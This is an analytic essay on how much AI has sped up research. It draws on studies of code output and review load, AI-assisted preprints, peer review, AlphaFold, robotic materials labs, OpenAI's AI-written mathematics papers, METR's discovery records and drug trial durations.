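Labour time can differ greatly from elapsed time. The climate scientists in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* logged 46.5 hours on their report, compared with their estimate of 100 to 200 hours or more without AI. This implies a speedup of roughly 2x to 4x in labour time, although the log excludes work done outside the software. The process still took five weeks, even though each scientist spent an average of only about three and a half hours on it. The organisers had set up three phases of drafting and editing, so faster writing would probably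 not have shortened the process by much.

Randomising whole projects would avoid these problems, but it would take many projects. If the median project takes 100 weeks and about two-thirds take between 61 and 165 weeks, researchers would need to randomise about 160 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.25x speedup at the usual significance level. They would then have to wait about two years for half of the projects to finish. Detecting a 1.04x speedup would take nearly 6,000 projects. Two new models came out during the eight-week biology trial, so a two-year trial would end with estimates for models that few people still used.

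The results of a small trial may not hold for a whole field. Speeding up 16 programmers with AI barely affects the people who review their code, but speeding up every programmer makes the review queue grow. A short trial can also miss gains that depend on reorganising the work, since a laboratory might need several projects to learn which experiments simulations can safely replace.

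## Records of code and papers when writing speeds up

Software companies and preprint servers record everything people submit to them, so researchers can follow thousands of authors for years, much longer than any trial has lasted. AI has greatly increased the amount of code people write, but the number of finished software products has grown much less. Scientists who use language models post more papers, although it is unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Someone has to review the additional code and papers.

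### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company paid for AI tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry.

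Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09x. Much else changed in that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This gave a main estimate of 1.46x. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%. The rest of the gain built up as developers used the tools more, so a trial lasting a few weeks would mostly miss it.

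The estimate depends on the method. Two techniques that compare each AI user only with people who hadn't yet started give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that both techniques understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, so heavy use may partly result from high output.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was only 12% and was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down programmers working on large, mature projects.

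### Who reviewed the extra code

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month while approving twice as many without comment.

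By a rough estimate that combines these shares with the growth in volume, about 1.7 times as many pull requests received a written human comment as before, and about nine times as many had no human review.

The queueing models predict long delays when reviewers' loads double, and some delays did appear. He and colleagues found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. In 2025, the time within which nine in ten merged changes were finished peaked at about 66 hours, then fell because more changes skipped human review. For changes that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

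There was no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, though, because laxer review would also keep it high. The share of pull requests undoing an earlier change fell slightly, which is a better sign. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6x, compared with 1.8x for all pull requests, but the fixes may have been for old faults. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These measures rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but it could still be declining gradually, because they can't detect faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

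Code in public software projects also gets little review, although usually without the delays. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests written by AI agents merge faster on average than human ones, perhaps because agents get smaller, better-defined jobs. He and colleagues found longer delays after adjusting for size and author, so the two results don't conflict.

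*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Over time, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both human-written and AI-written code, which suggests that their attention is stretched generally. AI-written pull requests were also less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

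### From code to software that people use

Merged code still has to be turned into a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that developers publish. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a job alone.

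| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. They compared the two developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. People may also adopt new tools just as they get busy, so the researchers ran the same test on Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, while adopters of agents that work alongside the developer made 109% more. Busy periods could explain some of the gain, but not most of it.

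The totals in the table are sums of separate effects. Demirer and colleagues estimated the autocomplete effect from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent effects from people who adopted agents in 2025, so they didn't observe any one group reaching 2.8x. They also averaged percentage gains across developers, which gives a lot of weight to those who had been doing very little. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

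The releases figure covers only developers who had published something shortly before adopting the tool, and 30 weeks may be too short to measure the effect, which was still building. Agents that work alone contribute nothing to the figure because they can't publish releases. The gain from the other agents was 20% overall, but 29% for Claude Code and about zero for the other two tools that Demirer and colleagues report separately.

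Demirer and colleagues used the pattern to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. They fitted their model to autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was σ = 0.25, with the earlier stage's output carrying three-quarters of the weight. If output at one stage rises by a factor A, output at the next then rises by a factor of

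(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 1.54x for files, and applying it five times gives 1.09x for releases. The measured figures were 1.51x and 1.10x. Even with infinitely fast code writing, the formula would give only 1.09x for releases, so by 2022 autocomplete had already produced almost all the speedup in releases that faster typing of code could.

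This σ is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used for the whole economy, and it comes from a production process that resembles research more closely than the whole economy does. The estimate is still rough, because Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five data points, assumed that both were the same at every stage, and held human effort at the later stages fixed, although a developer who writes code faster can spend more time preparing releases. For agents that work alongside the developer, the same formula underpredicts the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds. One would expect this if agents also help directly with the later stages, in which case the gap between code and releases could narrow.

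Demirer and colleagues also found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, was flat or falling. These are trends over time without a control group, so other changes in the app market may have affected them.

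The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the extra apps aren't even giving people better matches for unusual tastes. If the number of releases doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. The extra apps may also be good but hard to find, which Demirer and colleagues accept as a possible reason for the flat total. And the data leave out software that organisations use only internally, which would include much of the code that laboratories write for themselves.

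### Scientists who write with AI

AI use is harder to track in scientific papers because authors rarely say when they started using it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, built a detector by asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and comparing the wording with the originals. They applied the detector to abstracts from 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They counted a scientist as an AI user from the first abstract the detector flagged.

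After that point, authors' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv, and by 59.8% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions. Gains were largest (up to 89%) for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and smallest (24% to 46%) for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern is consistent with AI mainly saving people the effort of writing in a second language.

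The method may exaggerate the gain. Suppose AI has no effect on output and the detector flags one paper in ten at random. A scientist who writes ten papers then has a 65% chance of counting as an AI user, while one who writes two has a 19% chance. Scientists whose output is rising are therefore more likely to join the AI group, which makes AI appear to have caused the rise. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) explains this objection and concludes that the design can't identify the benefit of AI, though there may still be one. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link against the objection. Another study that the *Arms Race* review cites found gains of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but it also identified AI users from their text. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect.

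Even if the 36% gain in papers is real, research might not have grown by as much. Kusumegi and colleagues note that language models probably helped most with writing in this period. Writing takes ten weeks of the 100-week project, so a team that could write instantly would finish only 1.11x as many projects. A larger rise in papers would have to come from help with other steps, finishing work that would otherwise have been abandoned, or dividing the same results among more papers.

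### Peer review with more to read

Every submitted paper needs reviewers. The 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, received 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 reviews, or roughly four per paper. If each review took six hours, the figure Hebenstreit and colleagues cite for one round, reviewers spent about 168,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A 36% increase in submissions would add about 60,000 hours.

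AI also makes weak papers harder to spot. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of the writing in each abstract, using sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Publication is a crude measure of quality, but reviewers' scores for the 2024 conference submissions showed the same reversal, which makes the finding fairly convincing. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions.

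Peer review may slow discovery less than its long delays suggest. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 199 days between a preprint and its publication in a journal. Removing that wait from their panel's 72-month projects would speed them up by about 1.1x. Researchers willing to rely on preprints don't have to wait, much as the software company avoided its queue by merging unreviewed changes. The delay matters more for people who need a published paper, such as a student looking for a job or a group applying for a grant.

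Blekhman expects peer review to remain a bottleneck unless institutions change, because journals can now take months just to find willing reviewers. He would like manuscripts to be reviewed and published within two weeks. Because most of the delay is waiting, an AI that replaced one reviewer could save months. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' panel, three of eight researchers thought a 100x speedup of publication was plausible, but one said the speed of peer review "cannot be changed".

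The software company replaced much of its human review within months, but journals may find it harder to do this safely. A developer can undo a faulty change in minutes, and automatic tests catch many faults before anyone sees them. A wrong result in a paper may mislead other laboratories for years. *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (2026) notes that some journals forbid AI-written reviews while others encourage AI help with particular tasks. It cites a survey by the physics publisher IOP in which 35% of respondents expected AI to harm peer review and 29% expected it to help.

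Blekhman also argues that AI reduces the work of producing papers but not the work of producing knowledge. If so, the extra papers use up attention that better ones need. Suppose reviewers can read 100 papers carefully and receive 100, of which 30 are good. AI then raises submissions to 150, of which 35 are good. If the reviewers can't tell which are good and choose 100 at random, they will read about 23 good papers, down from 30. An AI filter that removed half of the weak papers without losing any good ones would leave about 93 papers, and the reviewers could read all 35 good ones.

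## Fields where one research step became fast

Protein biology, materials science and mathematics show the effect of speeding up one step more clearly than counts of code and papers, which mix many kinds of work. In each field, AI now takes hours or minutes to do a step that used to take months or years. Biologists responded by studying different proteins, but early drug research on those proteins hasn't visibly increased. Materials scientists have far more predicted crystals than they can make. In mathematics, which has almost no physical step, AI now writes proofs faster than people can read them.

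### AlphaFold and the experiments it might have replaced

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does and how a drug might attach to it. Measuring one shape takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Fifty years of this work produced about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

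AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, partly by comparing related proteins in many species. DeepMind put 365,000 predictions online in July 2021 and had more than 200 million there a year later. According to DeepMind's *Impact stories*, a prediction takes minutes. If measuring a shape takes a year and predicting it takes ten minutes, this step is about 50,000 times faster.

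Laboratories nevertheless kept measuring protein structures at the same rate. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024, and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so teams weren't just finishing old projects. Biologists as a whole also didn't move towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, although Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

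Some scientists may prefer the work they trained for, but AlphaFold's predictions also have limits. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, whereas a chemist may need the shape the protein takes with a particular drug molecule attached.

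AlphaFold sped up one step in determining protein structures by experiment. In x-ray crystallography, the most common method, a team grows crystals of the protein, fires x-rays at them and calculates the structure from the resulting pattern. The calculation is much easier if the team can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, just under half of the teams working on proteins with no similar solved structure were able to use this technique. That share rose by 21 percentage points after July 2021. By early 2024, among structures solved this way with no close relative in the archive, more than half of those with a reported starting model had used an AlphaFold prediction. Teams still have to grow the crystals and take them to a specialised x-ray facility.

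Hill and Stein also describe Cavalli's study of laboratories differently from Agrawal and colleagues, whose account appeared earlier. According to Hill and Stein, laboratories run by life scientists responded to the first AlphaFold by hiring more computer scientists, not more biologists. If so, the study is poor evidence that laboratories moved people to the slow step.

### Papers and patents after AlphaFold

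Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers whose papers build on AlphaFold submitted measured structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than other structural biologists. The total could still look flat, because papers citing AlphaFold accounted for only 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024, according to *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a preprint by Sun, Choi and Yin (2026). If those teams deposited 47% more because of AlphaFold, the total would be about 7% higher than without it, which would be easy to miss in Hill and Stein's counts. The true gain is probably smaller, because biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

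Other gains were modest. Researchers who built on AlphaFold published 2.5% more papers, and their laboratories published 5.1% more, though the laboratory result was only marginally significant. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite the work, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found similar increases for other recent advances in structural biology, including some that didn't use AI. They inferred AlphaFold use from citations, which overstates how much people relied on it, and they say they can't establish cause and effect. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, kept control of the methods.

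Hill and Stein have stronger evidence on what biologists did with the predictions. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had a measured structure in 2021, so AlphaFold added little about them. It gave the rest their first structure. Excluding papers that report structures, the number of papers on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the number on the already measured ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and papers on the newly predicted proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, so AlphaFold probably caused the shift.

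A relative increase could still come from biologists switching between proteins without producing more research in total. Before AlphaFold, each solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as each unsolved one, so unsolved proteins accounted for roughly 40% to 55% of all papers. Even if none of the extra papers replaced work on other proteins, a 16% to 25% rise in papers on the unsolved ones would increase total output by only about 6% to 14%.

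In one example, AlphaFold supplied a hypothesis, but testing it still took laboratory work. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but she did not know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction suggested that a little-known sperm protein joins two others to form the egg protein's partner. Pauli's team then confirmed this with experiments.

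Sun and colleagues found a similar change of direction. The share of newly measured structures that belonged to unfamiliar protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with high confidence.

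They explain this with a model in which a scientist weighs each project's chance of success and AI multiplies that chance. Suppose AI raises the chance from 80% to 88% for a familiar protein and from 20% to 50% for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar protein becomes relatively more attractive because its chance rises 2.5x, compared with 1.1x for the familiar one. By the formula for repeated attempts, a team would also succeed on it 2.5x sooner. A tool that helped most where data were already plentiful would push scientists toward familiar projects, which may be why the *Nature* study of 41 million papers found that AI users covered a narrower range of topics.

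### Why drugs did not arrive sooner

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, so Hill and Stein also looked at early binding tests in ChEMBL, a public database with more than 24 million results. In the three years after AlphaFold, these tests did not shift detectably towards the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise because only 1% of the proteins had any such tests, and much of the testing done by companies is never published, so the study could have missed a moderate increase.

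Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target about 15%, so chemists probably had not run out of useful ones. They think the more likely explanation is that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project. Before testing thousands of molecules, a company wants evidence from experiments in cells and animals that the protein is involved in a disease. Papers linking proteins with newly predicted structures to disease have increased since about 2023, so drug research may follow.

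AlphaFold also speeds up only a small part of a drug's development. Suppose finding the structure takes one year of a 12-year programme and nothing else can proceed in the meantime. An instant structure would bring the drug forward by a year, a speedup of 1.09x. Saquinavir, the first drug to block HIV's protease enzyme, was developed unusually quickly because regulators shortened their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. Even so, it was approved in 1995, six years after the enzyme's structure was published in 1989. Those years included animal studies and clinical trials, which AlphaFold does not replace.

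### Predicted crystals and a robotic laboratory

Materials science has a similar gap between prediction and use. When DeepMind announced GNoME's predictions of 380,000 stable crystals in 2023, its researchers reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, about 0.2%. Those laboratories weren't following GNoME's predictions, so the matches are evidence that the predictions can be right, but not that they sped up anyone's work. Predicting that a crystal is stable also doesn't show how to make it or what it would be good for.

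The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to speed up the making of new materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with x-rays, and software proposes a new recipe when an attempt fails. In 2023 its team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In 2024 a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop concluded that none of the 41 was new. They argued that the automated reading of the x-ray patterns was unreliable, and that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with such shared positions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples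 better.

If the critics are right, the laboratory made compounds quickly but discovered nothing in those 17 days. Faster synthesis gave the team more samples to identify, and identifying them took expertise that the robots lacked.

A widely cited 2024 preprint reported large gains in discovery after a company gave AI to its materials scientists. It can't be used as evidence, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author was a doctoral student, announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the results.

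### Mathematics

Duraisamy estimated that AI could accelerate 90% of pure mathematics. OpenAI soon tested this on a large scale, publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. They covered 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

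OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had such a proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported. An error in a plus or minus sign had broken an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's own audit or outside experts found the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the problems found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

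A Lean check removes most, but not all, of the work of confirming a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture and that the proof doesn't assume extra axioms. The article covers a smaller OpenAI release from August 2026. To check the translation in that release, a reader has 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages.

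These figures suggest that AI could speed up mathematics considerably. Suppose a problem takes one expert 50 weeks to solve and another two weeks to check. If AI solved it instantly and people checked it as before, the result would arrive 26x sooner. If Lean also cut the checking to two working days, the speedup would be 130x. OpenAI reported that the claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The problem had been open for nearly 90 years.

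But this calculation assumes that an expert is free to do the checking. If 58% of the 372 groups still need a person to follow every step, at two weeks each, checking them would take one expert more than eight years. Fifty specialists would need about nine weeks, if they did no other work and OpenAI published nothing more. The queueing models apply here because the company can produce results much faster than the number of specialists can grow.

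Readers also have to decide which results deserve their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and thought seven were relevant, and Lean had checked only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, a colleague recalls in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Others were more positive. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the release the start of a new era, and Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he read were better at citing other people's work.

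AI can also produce a lot of work that isn't worth checking. First Proof is a test that gave AI models research problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says the models together solved perhaps eight problems in the first round, but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Without Lean, someone has to read those pages to find the eight solutions.

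How much AI speeds up mathematics therefore depends partly on what counts as a result. Lean makes most of the human checking unnecessary if the goal is to know whether a statement is true. But if mathematicians want to understand why it is true and use the method elsewhere, reading and explaining are still most of the work, and a badly written proof slows both.

### METR's records of discovery

Two months before OpenAI's release, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithm design. METR looked for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026, whether or not anyone credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR audited their work but expects some mistakes to remain.

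The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The 2026 rates below are partial-year counts scaled up to a full year.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8x | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11x | 46% |
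| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5x | 1.3% |

The small shares of flaws credited to AI at Firefox and Microsoft could mean that finders don't always mention using it, or that people are looking harder. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, also thinks growing interest in bug-hunting may explain part of the rise. METR generally found less acceleration among more severe flaws. The exception was cURL, where reports above low severity rose from two of nine to 14 of 36.

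In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck recorded 10% more flaws that attackers had actually used than in the previous six months, while the total number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a report, so this gap may close. Alternatively, many of the extra flaws may matter little.

METR found that mathematics has probably sped up, but the evidence is weaker. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, nearly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, though paper counts have the problems described in the previous section. AI also helped to solve all or part of three problems from existing, well-known lists. Recorded solutions to the problems of Paul Erdős rose too, but they had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain, and their dates are unreliable. Epoch AI's *Announcing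 FrontierMath Erdős* counts 652 of the 1,217 problems in the main catalogue as still open.

The records for algorithms showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven long-running measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, file compression, and the time needed to train small AI models. Since 2013, Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the scale used to rate chess players, and that rate has not changed recently. AI set the latest recognised record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

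### Cheap tests, clear answers and many targets

METR's results on algorithms complicate the usual explanation that AI speeds up research wherever tests are easy to run and answers are clearly right or wrong. Timing code shows whether it is faster, yet these records barely improved. AI agents aren't obviously worse at such work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists optimisation, along with finding vulnerabilities, as work in which agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks.

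Part of the difference may come from how each field measures progress. Each new vulnerability adds one to the total, and a large program can contain hundreds. An algorithm record changes only when someone beats the best result so far. If each attempt yields a gain of random size, with large gains exponentially rarer than small ones, the best of 1,000 attempts is on average only about 1.44 times as large as the best of 100. Ten times as many bug searches would find about ten times as many bugs, as long as plenty were left. The example exaggerates the difference because real records build on earlier ones, but the same amount of extra AI work should still raise a count more than a record.

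METR suggests other explanations, including more spending on finding vulnerabilities and secrecy at AI companies, which have good reason not to publish faster algorithms. Even a published gain can have little effect on the whole system. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI that searches for better algorithms, made one calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, and total training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's formula, that calculation originally took about 5% of training time.

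The strongest acceleration therefore appears where tests are easy to run, answers are clear and there are many separate targets. Vulnerabilities meet all three conditions, and so do open mathematical problems when Lean can check the proofs. Protein structure prediction also meets them, since scientists can compare a predicted structure with a measured one and there are millions of proteins. But biologists still need experiments in cells and animals to find out whether a protein causes a disease.

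## How long clinical trials and drug approval take

After biologists learn that a protein causes a disease, it usually takes more than a decade to develop a medicine, and most of that time is spent testing in people. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024) put the median time from a drug's first patent or first human trial to its American launch at between 11 and 16 years, depending on the year. Aitken heads the research institute of IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for drug makers and sells data about them. Most of the AI deals that drug companies signed in 2025 were for discovering drugs rather than testing them, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). How much AI discovery tools speed up drug development therefore depends on how much of the time comes before trials, and on whether trials can be shortened too.

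### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent enough and stays in the body long enough to be useful. Biologists test it in cells and animals to see whether it works and is safe. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the time from discovery to a candidate ready for formal animal testing at five to six years or more. Some animal work can't be hurried because, as Blekhman points out, the animals in certain disease models have to grow old before they show a result.

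Few treatments tested in animals become medicines. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* covers 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had been approved.

To test a drug in people in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains the animal results, a description of the chemistry and manufacturing, and plans for the trials. The company can start the trials 30 days later unless the FDA orders it to wait, according to *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes*. Preparing the application takes much longer than this 30-day wait.

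The trials then run in three phases. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* gives their usual sizes. Phase 1 tests safety in 100 people or fewer, who are usually healthy. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, and at what dose, in 100 to 500 patients with the disease. Phase 3 weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, usually in thousands of patients.

If the results are good, the company applies for approval. The FDA aims to review a standard application in ten months and a priority one in six, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves the drug industry. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments. For a new molecule, the review period starts when the FDA accepts the application, about 60 days after it arrives. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days for a standard review, not counting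 the time the company takes to answer its questions.

### How long each phase takes and how many drugs pass

The table combines average durations for 2011 to 2020, from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, with two sets of success rates for 2014 to 2023. One set is from the data company Citeline, as reported in Chancellor (2024), *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, and the other is from Aitken.

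| Stage | Average time | Share that pass (Citeline) | Share that pass (IQVIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28% | 39% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55% | 64% |
| Application and review | 1.3 years | 92% | 86% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 10.5 years | 6.7% | 11.9% |

Citeline's figures cover 10,954 programmes, where a programme is one drug for one disease. Of every 1,000 that enter phase 1, about 473 go on to phase 2, 132 to phase 3 and 73 to the regulator, which approves 67. That is about one approval for every 15 programmes that enter human testing.

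IQVIA's figure is nearly twice as high, partly because the two companies count differently. IQVIA counts a phase as a success if the drug reaches any higher phase. Its 11.9% is the average of ten yearly rates, which ranged from 5.9% in 2022 to 24.5% in 2015, so comparing a new kind of drug with a single year's rate could be misleading by a factor of two in either direction.

The success rate has also fallen. Earlier editions of the Citeline analysis put it at 10.4% in 2014 and 7.9% in 2021. Most of the fall happened in phase 1, where the pass rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor explains that companies now often give drugs to patients in phase 1 and look for early signs that they work, so they abandon weak candidates sooner. This saves time later, but pass rates in phases 2 and 3 have fallen too, and failures in phase 3 cost the most.

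The odds vary widely by disease. The table compares Citeline's rates with those in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*.

| Disease area | Phase 1 to approval (Citeline) | Phase 1 to approval (*Costs of Drug Development*) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| Infections | 8.4% | 15.5% |
| Heart and circulation | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Nervous system | 5.3% | 6.7% |
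| Cancer | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Lungs and airways | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| All | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Both sources rank blood diseases highest and cancer at or near the bottom, but their figures for infections and lung disease differ almost twofold. Some of the gaps come from how each source groups drugs. Citeline, for instance, counts psychiatric drugs separately from neurological ones and gives the psychiatric drugs a rate of 8.8%.

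*Six decades of evidence* estimates that the drug failure rate has been between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s, and attributes about 77% of the reported failures to biological causes. The paper replies to a critic who blames company decisions and economics for more of the failures, so the exact share is disputed. If the 77% figure is roughly right, better organisation could make trials faster but would not make many more drugs succeed.

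### Why the published totals differ

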